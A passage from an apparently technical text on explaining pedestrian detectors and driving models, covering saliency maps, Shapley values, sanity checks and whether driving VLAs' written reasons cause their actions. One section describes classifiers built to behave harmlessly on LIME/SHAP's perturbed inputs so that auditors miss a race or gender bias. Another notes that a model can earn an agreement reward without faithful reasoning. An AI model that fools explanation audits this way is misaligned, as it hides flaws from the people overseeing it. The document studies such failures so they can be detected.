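*IG*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x̄* + α(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

The result depends on the baseline. With a black image as the baseline, the toy detector's score is 1 along the whole path and both pixels still get zero. With a baseline image of *x*₁ = 0.8 and *x*₂ = 0.5, the first pixel gets 0.6, the whole difference between the two images' scores.

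SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps for many noisy copies of the image. Guided Backprop discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass, which produces sharp, attractive outlines. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps in the network's last convolutional layer, which are coarse and each respond to some pattern. It weights them by the score's gradient and adds them up. If each map has one value for every 32 × 32 pixels, Grad-CAM can show that a pedestrian's legs mattered, but not whether a narrow strip on the trousers did.

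### Hiding parts of the image

Other methods need only the network's inputs and outputs. LIME divides the image into regions, hides random selections of them and records the network's score each time. It then fits a linear model *g* with one coefficient per region, and these coefficients are the explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the quantity that the model minimises as

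Σ [*f*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′)]² π(*x*′) + Ω(*g*).

Here *f*(*x*′) is the network's score for an altered image *x*′, π gives more weight to images close to the original, and Ω penalises models with many non-zero coefficients.

A pedestrian detector can draw many boxes in one image, so the engineer has to choose which one to explain. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) describes D-RISE, which covers the image with random masks, runs the detector on each masked version, and compares the resulting boxes with the chosen one. In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, Florez-Zela (2026) scores each masked image by multiplying each person box's confidence by its overlap with the chosen box and taking the highest result. Each region's value in the saliency map is the average score over the masks that left it visible.

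The target box can come from a human label, so D-RISE can also help explain why the detector missed a pedestrian. The engineer draws the box and lowers the detector's confidence threshold so that very weak detections count. If covering the reflective strips strengthens a weak detection, the strips are a plausible cause of the miss. If no masked image produces a box in the right place, the map stays empty.

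### A Shapley value by hand

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a result among its contributors. Suppose an image contains two cues, a pedestrian's legs and the crosswalk beneath them. The detector's confidence is 0.1 with neither cue visible, 0.5 with only the legs, 0.4 with only the crosswalk, and 0.9 with both.

The legs' contribution depends on the order in which the engineer reveals the cues. Revealing them first raises the confidence from 0.1 to 0.5, and revealing them second raises it from 0.4 to 0.9. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

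legs: ½ [(0.5 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.4)] = 0.45

crosswalk: ½ [(0.4 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.5)] = 0.35

They add up to 0.8, the difference between the detector's output with both cues and with neither. The crosswalk accounts for almost half of this, although it is not part of the person. This suggests that the detector relies on context and may miss people away from crossings.

The Shapley values alone cannot confirm this, because detectors that behave differently can share them:

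| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence with neither cue | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Legs only | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Crosswalk only | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of the legs | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shapley value of the crosswalk | 0.35 | 0.35 |

If the threshold for reporting a pedestrian is 0.6, detector A misses people away from crosswalks. Detector B finds them but also reports a pedestrian at an empty crosswalk, which could cause ghost braking. The engineer should therefore look at the four confidences as well as the two averages.

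With 20 regions there are over a million combinations to test, so SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, estimates them from a sample. One version, KernelSHAP, fits a linear model as LIME does. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, give the weight for an image that shows *k* of *M* regions as

(*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *k*) · *k* · (*M* − *k*)],

where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* regions. With ten regions, an image that shows one of them weighs 70 times as much as an image that shows five. These weights make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. According to Chauhan and colleagues, no other values satisfy three conditions together: the contributions match the network's output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature that contributes more never gets a lower value.

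### Editing the scene

Hiding part of an image leaves a patch that would not appear on a real street. A counterfactual explanation instead compares the original image with a realistic version that has one thing changed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) used an image-editing model to change traffic lights from green to red and to add stop signs or pedestrians, while keeping the car's past motion and intended route the same. In one example, a red light changed the network's planned path from driving on to a full stop.

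This addresses an engineer's question more directly than a saliency map does, because it shows what the network does when the suspected cause changes. Its weakness is that an image-editing model may also alter the shadows or the texture of the road, and Gagvani and colleagues warn that imperfect edits can lead to attributing the effect to the wrong feature. As with the edited reflective strips, a second edit of similar size, such as changing the colour of a parked car, can serve as a control.

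### Looking inside the network

Concept-based methods search a network's internal values for things that people have names for. For example, engineers can train a small classifier to recognise from these values whether a head is present at some position. In *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, Schwalbe (2023), then at the supplier Continental, proposes using this to check the rule that where there is a head, there must be a person. If the internal values indicate a head but the detector reports nobody there, information about part of the person was present in the network but was lost in later processing. Schwalbe's slides describe the method without giving results.

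Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its output. Gagvani and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's values as a combination of a few active features from a larger set. Each feature is meant to stand for one thing, whereas a single neuron may respond to several. They grouped features that tended to be active together, and the groups matched the intended route (left, right or straight on) with 98.3% accuracy. The network receives the route as an input, which makes this accuracy less surprising.

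They also tested whether features cause behaviour. For each edit that should make the car stop, they recorded how much a feature responded, then amplified that feature and measured the change in braking. The response and the change in braking had the same direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The correlation between them was 0.17, so the response accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the braking effect. An engineer who named a feature "red light" from the images that activate it could easily be wrong about what the feature does.

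### Does the map depend on the network?

An engineer can check an attribution in four steps:

1. Give the network random weights and compute the map again. The map should change.
2. Delete the highlighted pixels. The detector's confidence should fall further than when she deletes an equally large area elsewhere.
3. Apply a method that works differently. It should highlight the same regions.
4. Repeat the run with new random masks, or on the next image in the video. The map should stay roughly the same.

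Adebayo and colleagues introduced the random-weights test. They replaced the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 layer by layer, starting at the output. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the Guided Backprop maps did not, even when no trained weights were left. They also trained networks to memorise more than 95% of a set of training images with shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in the image. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no network.

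The experiment also showed that judging a map by eye is unreliable. The outline of a bird remained visible in the Integrated Gradients map after several blocks of layers had random weights, even though the map's positive and negative values were no longer related to the original ones.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) question how much the test can show, because its images mostly contained a single centred object. An untrained network may also respond to the only object in the picture, in which case its map should resemble the trained network's. They therefore joined pairs of pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label only one of the two. Guided Backprop passed this version of the test, because it highlighted the relevant picture for the trained network and both pictures for the untrained one.

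Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a map of random noise scores very well on these checks because it changes completely every time. In some networks, randomising one layer barely changes the output, so a faithful map should barely change either. The researchers also blurred the regions that the maps highlighted and measured the effect on the network, and found that Guided Backprop did better on this test than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients.

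Neither reply justifies a map that stays the same when the network's behaviour changes completely. But passing the test proves little, and a failure counts only if the random weights changed the output. For a pedestrian detector, the engineer should run the test on street scenes with several people and objects.

The engineer should also run the check on the detector she intends to use. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four gradient methods on three detectors and judged by eye how the maps changed for 15 detections. All four methods scored 7, the maximum, on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two Guided Backprop variants scored 1 and the two Integrated Gradients variants scored 5. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the detector matters more than the method. EfficientDet-D0 contains no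 ReLUs, so Guided Backprop discards nothing there and works like the plain gradient, which may be part of the reason.

### Deleting what the map highlights

In a deletion test, the engineer removes pixels in order of their attribution, highest first, and records the detector's confidence after each step. If the attribution map is faithful, confidence drops sharply early on, so the area under the confidence curve is small. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists three choices that affect the result: the size of the removed pieces, what replaces them, and whether the tester measures confidence in the predicted class or the correct one.

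Replacing pixels to test an explanation can itself change the detector's output. If a black rectangle covers a pedestrian's legs, the detector may miss the person because the rectangle is unusual, not because the legs are hidden. ROAR addresses this by removing the pixels from the training images as well and training a new network. Several attribution methods then do hardly better than a random ranking of pixels, but the test evaluates the new network instead of the one in the car. ROAD fills the gaps with more natural-looking values.

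Neither has settled which attribution method is best. According to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), ROAR and most tests without retraining can rate a method highly when testers delete the most important pixels first, and poorly when they start with the least important. ROAD's results vary with the network, the dataset and the length of training. Hiding one patch at a time generally does well in these tests, while Integrated Gradients does not. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE, the version of D-RISE for classifiers, as a baseline. Access to the network's internals doesn't help the engineer unless it makes a method more faithful than RISE.

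Florez-Zela's audit is especially relevant to the running example because it tests explanations of a pedestrian detector. It applies D-RISE to the detector YOLOv8s on 300 pedestrians from each of the driving datasets PIE and JAAD. Each map uses 2,000 masks, and the deletion test blacks out up to half of the area around the person, though the paper's list of parameters gives 30%.

On PIE, the area under the deletion curve averaged 0.083 for the third of pedestrians with the lowest confidence and 0.200 for the third with the highest. A smaller area normally indicates a better explanation, but a curve that starts lower also has less room beneath it, and the starting scores averaged 0.34 in the weak group and 0.74 in the strong group. Dividing the areas by these scores gives 0.25 and 0.27, which removes most of the difference. Across all 600 pedestrians, the correlation between starting score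 and area was 0.76. An engineer investigating near misses works with weak detections, where an uncorrected deletion test makes any explanation look good.

Florez-Zela therefore compares only detections with similar starting scores. For scores between 0.2 and 0.8, the explanations were still less faithful on PIE than on JAAD. If one pedestrian were picked at random from each dataset, the one from PIE would have the worse result about seven times out of ten. A map that passes the test on one set of recordings may thus fail on another. However, a map that fails on PIE could still be correct if the detector has more cues for the people in that dataset, because it could lose the highlighted cues and still recognise the person from the rest.

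### Comparing methods and repeating the run

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. When the team compared methods on an image classifier, the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.001. LIME and KernelSHAP, which rank whole regions, had a correlation of 0.90.

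Neither number shows which methods are right. LIME and KernelSHAP both hide regions and fit a linear model, so they can share the same error. Two maps that both highlight the pedestrian can still rank thousands of unimportant background pixels differently. In 86% of the responses to a survey by the same team, practitioners either resolved such conflicts with an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

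*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the network so that explanation methods agree more, but two methods can agree on the wrong cause. It would be more useful to treat each saliency map as a hypothesis about why the detector failed. Suppose the detector misses a person wearing reflective strips, and D-RISE highlights the strips while Grad-CAM highlights the wet road behind them. The engineer can edit the strips and the road one at a time and see which edit makes the detector find the person.

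Repeating the run with different masks shows how much of a map is due to chance. Suppose the score varies from mask to mask with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each region is visible in half the masks. With 100 masks, the difference between a region's average score when visible and when hidden has a standard error of 0.04, so a contribution of 0.03 is too small to distinguish from noise. With 2,000 masks, the standard error falls to 0.009. Florez-Zela repeats every explanation with five sets of masks and averages the results.

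Computing a gradient map again for the same image gives the same map, so repeating the run doesn't test the explanation. The engineer can instead compare the map with one for the next video frame, a tenth of a second later, in which the person looks almost the same. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites work in which changes too small for people to see altered a saliency map.

### Explanations that conceal a flaw

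The errors in explanations described so far were accidental, but Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can also cause them deliberately. They built classifiers that based their decisions on real inputs, for example about a defendant's risk of reoffending, entirely on race or gender. LIME and SHAP test a classifier on artificially altered inputs, which are easy to tell apart from real ones, so the classifiers could be built to behave harmlessly on the altered inputs.

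LIME ranked an irrelevant feature as most important in every case on two of three datasets and in 91% of cases on the third. SHAP was somewhat harder to deceive. The deception worked in 84% to 100% of cases with one decoy feature and in about 70% with two. The classifiers built to deceive SHAP also made the same decisions as the originals in only 75% to 91% of cases, so comparing their decisions with the originals' could expose them.

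Chauhan and colleagues repeated the experiment on one dataset and got nearly the same results. They then multiplied LIME's values by SHAP's, and the combined method failed more gradually as the manipulation improved. They did not test the combined method against a classifier built to deceive it, which a determined developer would try to build.

These experiments used tables of personal data, not images, but the weakness they exploit also matters for an honest manufacturer. The detector never saw black squares in training, so it may behave differently on masked images than on the road. An assessor who suspects deception can instead use real photographs, such as ones of the same person on and off a crosswalk.

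### Planting a known flaw

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a real detector, but engineers can test explanation methods on a network they have trained with a flaw they chose. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes such a test, in which the training pictures of cars have a small white square in one corner. The network learned to use the square as a shortcut. In pictures with the square, the highest point of the map fell on that corner 96% of the time for the gradient method and 100% of the time for Grad-CAM.

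In pictures without the square, the figures were 56% and 92%. The book presents this as a strength of Grad-CAM, because the method exposes the shortcut even when the square is absent. But a map that marks an empty corner explains that particular picture poorly. The test also needs a control, because a method that always highlights corners would otherwise pass. The book includes one, a network trained without the square.

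Shortcuts like this occur in practice. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a pneumonia-detection network that relied on markers that differed between hospitals. A pedestrian detector could use crosswalks in the same way. A team can test whether its method would reveal this by training a second detector on images in which nearly all pedestrians are on crosswalks, then checking whether the maps highlight the crosswalks.

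### Defects found in driving networks

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied such methods to two research networks, iPad and GTRS, which score many candidate paths for the car and choose the best. When they removed the rear camera's image from iPad's input, the internal features they were monitoring did not change. They also found no measurable gradient from the output to that camera. The network had evidently not learned to use the camera, so a manufacturer who relied on it to protect the car from traffic behind would have been mistaken.

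In GTRS, a feature that responds to a car close ahead also affected the score for obeying traffic lights. Cars often stop behind one another at lights, so the network had probably learned this correlation. The tests did not reveal the problem, because GTRS had a near-perfect traffic-light score of 0.9987. The engineers still don't know whether the network would run a red light on an empty road, but they now know to test that scene.

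They also found a feature that had a negative influence on several scores, and two others closely correlated with it. Switching off all three, without retraining the network, had these effects on a benchmark of recorded drives:

| Measure (higher is better) | Features on | Features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Avoiding collisions the car would cause | 0.918 | 0.972 |
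| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The repair raised the overall score by 0.069 over the original network, compared with 0.097 over the network with a sparse autoencoder inserted. Motzkus and Bernhard needed the autoencoder to reach the features, but inserting it lowered the score from 0.524 to 0.496, even though it preserved 99.5% of the variation in the internal values. A different autoencoder raised the score to 0.552 with nothing switched off, so part of such a gain can come from the insertion itself. The repaired network also made 16% less progress, which gives the car fewer chances to hit something. An assessor would want to see the same gain on recordings that played no part in choosing the features, and to know what in the scene activates those features.

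Engineers can find some defects in pedestrian detectors without explanation methods. For example, comparing miss rates between groups is enough to reveal the bias against children and people with darker skin that Kuznietsov and colleagues mention. Explanations are useful afterwards, when engineers have to decide what to change. A higher camera resolution may help if the detector misses children because they are small in the image, but if it misses them because few appear in the training data, the engineers need more pictures of children.

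How much engineers can learn about a trained network also depends on decisions made before training. Motzkus and Bernhard could trace the "car ahead" feature to the traffic-light score because GTRS calculates a separate score for each aspect of driving. iPad's scoring focuses on a single overall number, which makes such a link much harder to find.

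## Building a component whose reasoning can be read

Engineers can make a component far more readable than GTRS is with its separate scores. Kuznietsov and colleagues list such interpretable design as one of five uses of XAI in driving. The options range from a braking rule that fits on one line to a network with billions of parameters that writes a sentence about each manoeuvre. The most readable options work only after another component has detected the pedestrian, because nobody knows how to write such rules for pixels.

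### Rules, trees and searches

In the running example, a braking rule is easy to write: brake if a reported pedestrian in the car's path is closer than *vt* + *v*²/2*a*. Where nobody knows the right formula, engineers can derive rules by training a decision tree on recorded driving. The training procedure searches for the yes-or-no question that best separates the moments when the driver braked from all others, then repeats this within each of the two groups the question creates. A reviewer can read the tree from top to bottom as a set of rules, such as "if the speed is above 40 km/h and the gap is below 19 metres, brake".

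Such a tree tests one quantity at a time, so it can only approximate the braking formula in steps. With one braking distance for every 10 km/h, it has to use 19 metres for all speeds between 40 and 50 km/h. At just over 40 km/h the car needs only 13.3 metres, so it brakes up to 5.7 metres too early. Steps of 1 km/h reduce the excess to 0.6 metres, but the reviewer then has to check 50 distances instead of five.

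A planner can also search through named manoeuvres. Say a man is standing behind a parked van, and a prediction module gives a 10% chance that he will step out. The planner simulates both possibilities for each manoeuvre and calculates the expected penalty. Keeping to 50 km/h has a penalty of 0 if he stays and 1,000 if he steps out, so its expected penalty is 100. Slowing to 30 km/h has a penalty of 2 either way, and stopping has a penalty of 10. The planner slows down because that has the lowest expected penalty. An engineer can read this reason from the numbers, and can also work out that the planner would have kept its speed if the chance of him stepping out were below 0.2%.

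Real planners compare sequences of several manoeuvres. A choice of five manoeuvres at each of four steps already gives 625 sequences, before counting what other road users might do. Monte Carlo tree search therefore simulates only a sample, mostly the sequences that look best so far. IGP2, a planner Albrecht and colleagues described in 2021, works this way. But the 10% usually comes from a neural network, and the search does not show why the network produced that figure.

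### A concept bottleneck for the pedestrian detector

Koh and colleagues proposed a readable design for images in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A first network scores concepts that people have named, and a simple formula calculates the output from these scores alone. For the pedestrian detector, the concepts could be a head, legs and an upright posture, each with a score from 0 to 1. An illustrative formula is

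*P*(pedestrian) = σ(3 · head + 3 · legs + 2 · upright − 5),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The detector reports a pedestrian if the result is above 0.5.

| Object | Head | Legs | Upright | *P*(pedestrian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in ordinary clothes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Man in reflective strips | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Child half hidden by a parked car | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
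| Round sign on a post | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

The detector misses the man in reflective strips. An engineer sees that his legs are in plain view, although the network scored them only 0.1, so she changes that score to 1 and recalculates. The probability rises to 0.88. Changing only the head score to 1 gives 0.48, and changing only the posture score gives 0.43. The legs score was therefore the decisive error, so she can collect more images of legs in reflective strips and retrain the first network. Nobody can make such corrections during an emergency stop, although a second sensor might supply some of them.

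The child's legs really are hidden, so the score of 0.0 is correct and the problem is in the formula. Without visible legs, the highest possible result is σ(3 + 2 − 5) = 0.5, so the detector can never report anyone whose legs are out of sight. A reviewer can work this out from the formula alone. Changing the −5 to −4 raises the child's result to 0.62, but it also raises the round sign's to 0.60, which could cause ghost braking. The detector needs another concept, such as a face or an arm, and annotators will have to label it in the training images.

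### How information leaks past the concepts

The formula is readable only to the extent that each score measures the concept it is named after. If engineers train both stages together, training also adjusts the scores to improve the final answer, and information about crosswalks helps predict where pedestrians are. No concept stands for crosswalks, but the network can encode this information in another score. It might give the round sign a legs score of 0.0 on an ordinary street and 0.4 beside a crosswalk, which raises the probability from 0.35 to 0.65. An engineer reading the 0.4 would think that the network had detected something like legs.

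She can test for this by editing the crosswalk out of the image and checking whether the legs score changes. To reduce leakage, she can train the first network on the concept labels alone and round each score to 0 or 1 before applying the formula. Rounding leaves only eight possible combinations, which can carry very little hidden information. In this example, it also turns the formula into a simple rule that reports a pedestrian whenever the head and legs scores both round to 1. However, the detector then treats an uncertain score of 0.55 the same as a score of 1.

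### Prototypes

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen et al., 2019) introduced the best-known version. During training, the network selects typical patches, such as a pair of legs or a head in profile, as prototypes. It then measures how similar each region of a new image is to each prototype, converts the similarities into scores and adds them up. The engineer can see both the region and the patch it matched. If the legs of the man in reflective strips best match a striped road barrier, that match probably explains the error.

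But the network measures closeness between its own internal values, which may not reflect what a person would call similar. Two patches could match because both are bright at the top. To check this, she has to edit the brightness and run the detector again, as she would with a saliency map.

### Maps inside an end-to-end network

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a 68-million-parameter end-to-end driving network that uses a front camera. In the first stage of training, the network learns to draw a top-down map of the scene and put boxes around objects. Engineers attach the planner only after that stage. If the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, they can check whether the pedestrian is missing from the map, which suggests a perception problem, or drawn correctly, which suggests a problem in the planner.

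They cannot be certain, because the planner uses 64 sets of internal values rather than the map, which a separate part of the network draws from those values. The values may contain information about a pedestrian who is missing from the map, and the planner may not take account of a pedestrian whom the map shows. As with the concept scores, information can affect the action without passing through the part that people read.

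KE:SAI trained the network in stages mainly to prevent shortcuts. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a network that knows the car's current speed can predict its future speed well by assuming that it will stay the same. Such a network brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. The engineers therefore withheld the speed until the network had learned to interpret the images.

### Models that write a reason

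Written explanations of driving actions go back to BDD-X, a dataset that Kim and colleagues published in 2018 with *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*. Annotators watched videos of people driving and wrote down what the car did and why. They could not ask the drivers, so the reasons they gave are guesses. In 2024 Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, ran tests on public roads of LINGO-2, a model that drove and commented on its driving.

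LINGO-2 is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and text and outputs driving actions. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are the same type, and *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) explains how they work. One network reads the images, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, and writes a sentence linking a driving decision to its causes. A second network, the action expert, refines random numbers in ten steps into accelerations and curvatures, which determine the path. During these steps, it has access to the first network's internal values for both the images and the sentence.

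NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes its training sentences from 700,000 video segments labelled by people and by OpenAI's GPT-5. Each label is tied to a particular moment, often half a second before the car changes its behaviour. The labeller first lists possible causes from the preceding two seconds, so the reason cannot refer to something the driver had not yet seen. The labeller then looks at the next six seconds, picks from 15 named decisions, such as yielding or turning, and writes the sentence. This procedure is much stricter than free commentary, but the labeller is still an outsider explaining why a human driver acted.

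After imitating these labels, the model practises with rewards. A large language model grades how well each reason matches the labelled one, on a scale from 0 to 5. A set of rules also checks whether the planned path does what the sentence describes. NVIDIA measured the effect of each reward on a small version with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Grade of the reasons | Reason and path agree | Path error | Close encounters |
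|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reward for agreement added | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Reward for safety added | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

In the second row, the model's reasons improved by almost half but agreed less with the car's path, which should worry anyone who judges a model by its explanations. Adding a reward for agreement fixed this, but a model can also earn that reward by describing a path it would have chosen without that reasoning.

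### What the reasons add to the driving

On difficult recorded scenes, the model that wrote reasons had a path error of 0.87 metres, compared with 0.99 metres for a version trained to output only paths. It left the road in 11% of 75 simulated scenes, compared with 17% for the path-only version. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scene and well within the margin of error.

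In these comparisons, any benefit could come from the model using its written reason when it acts or from having learned to write reasons. *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by training three versions of a driving model on the same recordings. The first learned without reasons, and the second wrote a reason and used it when acting. The third, also called TacitVLA, learned to write reasons, but its action expert, the part that produces the driving actions, had no access to them. In 441 simulated scenes, the first version scored 46.4%, the second 52.3% and the third 52.5%, so learning to write reasons was enough to get the higher score.

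TacitVLA and the version that read its reason are less clearly equal on collisions. TacitVLA caused collisions in 6.7% of scenes and the other version in 5.5%, while the version without reasons caused them in 6.9%. But TacitVLA planned a path in 127 milliseconds, while the version that read its reason needed 269 because it had to finish writing the reason first. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2 metres in the extra 142 milliseconds. Lu and colleagues suggest that TacitVLA could write its reason while the car carries out the action. Such a reason might help an engineer, but it could not have caused the action.

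The newest Alpamayo model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, also saves time by writing a reason only when needed. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that the two-billion-parameter model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds on a car's computer to turn a camera image into a path. NVIDIA also reports that the model's driving improved by 48.9%, but it attributes this to training in a simulator, where the model's actions affect what happens next, so the figure does not measure what the reasons contribute.

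### Whether the stated reason caused the action

An engineer can test a written reason by changing it. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models while leaving the camera images untouched. In one type of edit, a language model rewrote the decision, for example turning a nudge to the left around a stopped truck into a nudge to the right. In another, they deleted the reason. They measured how far the planned path moved on average, and subtracted the movement that a harmless rewording caused. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. The results for three of the models on the same set of recordings were:

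| Model | Decision rewritten | Reason deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | under 0.01 m | 3.28 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m |

AutoVLA reacted more strongly to a missing reason than to a wrong one, which suggests that it depends more on having some text there than on what the text says. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the content. Rewriting the decision shifted the end of its path by 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a lane. The rewrite moved the path a fifth as much as blanking the cameras, which is about the most drastic change possible. The released Alpamayo-R1 weights had not gone through the reward training, and two other kinds of edit barely moved that model's path, so the rewards may have strengthened the link between reason and action.

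A stronger link between a model's written reasoning and the car's actions is not always safer. If the model wrote that the road was clear while the camera showed a pedestrian, the car should ignore the sentence, but the sentence would then not explain what the car did.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the direction stated in each model's original reasons matched the side where its path ended. They matched in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset for AutoVLA, but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5, slightly worse than chance. This measure may understate how often Alpamayo's reasons and path agree, because the reasons often describe small, temporary nudges. For example, a car that moves right around a truck and then returns to the middle of a lane that bends left will end up on the left. Comparing the path with the lane at the moment of the manoeuvre would be fairer.

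Editing objects out of the images gave a clearer result. The new reasons no longer mentioned the removed object, so they were not just stock phrases. In some cases, however, the reason changed but the path did not. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated action changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its planned path stayed almost the same.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built a set of about 50,000 driving examples and trained models with different parts of the data removed. Removing the written reasoning hardly affected the planning scores, whereas removing the car's speed, past positions and route lowered them sharply. A model trained with neither camera images nor reasoning matched or beat one trained on all the data. This resembles the shortcut that KE:SAI tried to prevent and suggests that the scores hardly measure how a car reacts to what is in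 front of it.

A model that can answer questions about a scene does not necessarily drive well either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions such as whether the car would behave differently if a parked vehicle were absent. Random guessing would get 45.8% right. The best model, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, got 70.6%, while Alpamayo-1.5 got 36.9%. Wayve's research model SimLingo got 34.0%, although *Alpamayo-R1* credits it with leading results on a simulated driving test. Scores below guessing probably reflect trouble with the answer format as well as poor reasoning, because unreadable answers counted as wrong.

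Chembu and colleagues found practically no correlation between a model's answers and the accuracy of its paths. But with only 13 models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.55 to be distinguishable from chance. When they gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons, its path did not change at all. They tried this on only one scene, so the larger experiment by Manalu and colleagues deserves more weight.

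Kim and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on the internals of Alpamayo-1.5. They estimated how much each part of the language network mattered for writing the reason and for planning the path. The two rankings largely agreed in the first 22 of its 36 layers and diverged after that. When they removed the parts that mattered least for the path, the reasons broke down. A manufacturer that shrinks such a model to fit a car's computer therefore has to test the reasons again, even if the car still drives well.

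### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who worked on the prototype method, opposes explaining opaque models after the fact. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in places, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. She also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, because many different models often fit the same data about equally well and some of them are likely to be simple. She therefore proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well.

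Her first premise holds up well for driving. Saliency methods can give the same picture for different networks, and a written reason can change while the path stays the same. But an engineer who treats an explanation as a hypothesis and tests it by editing the image does not need the explanation to be right everywhere. The premise is a stronger objection to accepting an explanation without such a test.

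Whether transparency reduces accuracy depends on the task. Kuznietsov and colleagues call the trade-off "arguably, even non-existent", but Rudin makes the claim mainly for structured data with meaningful features. A planner that receives positions and speeds has such data. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner and colleagues reported that a rule-based planner drove better in simulation than the learned planners they compared it with. Their entry, which added a small learned part, won that year's competition on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving. The planners received the positions of other road users from the benchmark, so the result does not apply to finding a pedestrian in an image.

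The evidence is thinner for images. Koh and colleagues' concept models did about as well as an ordinary network at grading knee X-rays and somewhat worse at identifying birds. Neither task tests whether a model can detect a partly hidden child on a wet street, so a manufacturer would have to train a readable and an opaque pedestrian detector on the same data and compare their miss rates. If the readable one misses more pedestrians, Rudin's rule does not forbid the opaque one, and the choice depends on the rest of the car's design.

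Asking a network for readable output can help its performance. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, learning to write reasons improved the driving score by about six percentage points. But a network can drive well without writing reasons. KE:SAI reports that its network, which writes nothing, outperforms Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the same simulator. KE:SAI's network has less than a hundredth of Alpamayo 1.5's parameters and learned from about 1,800 hours of driving, compared with 80,000 for Alpamayo 1. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show how writing reasons affects performance. A network that writes reasons is also still opaque, so it does not meet Rudin's demand for an interpretable model.

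Training a model to drive can also damage its readable output. Chembu and colleagues compared four driving models with matching general-purpose models and found that the driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on question answering, with Alpamayo-1.5 losing the most. They attribute the losses to rewards that tie the reasoning to recorded paths, and found the smallest losses where the rewards graded the answers separately. Yet NVIDIA needed a reward that tied reasoning to paths to make the two agree. A team may have to use both kinds of reward and measure both the accuracy of the answers and the agreement between reasoning and path.

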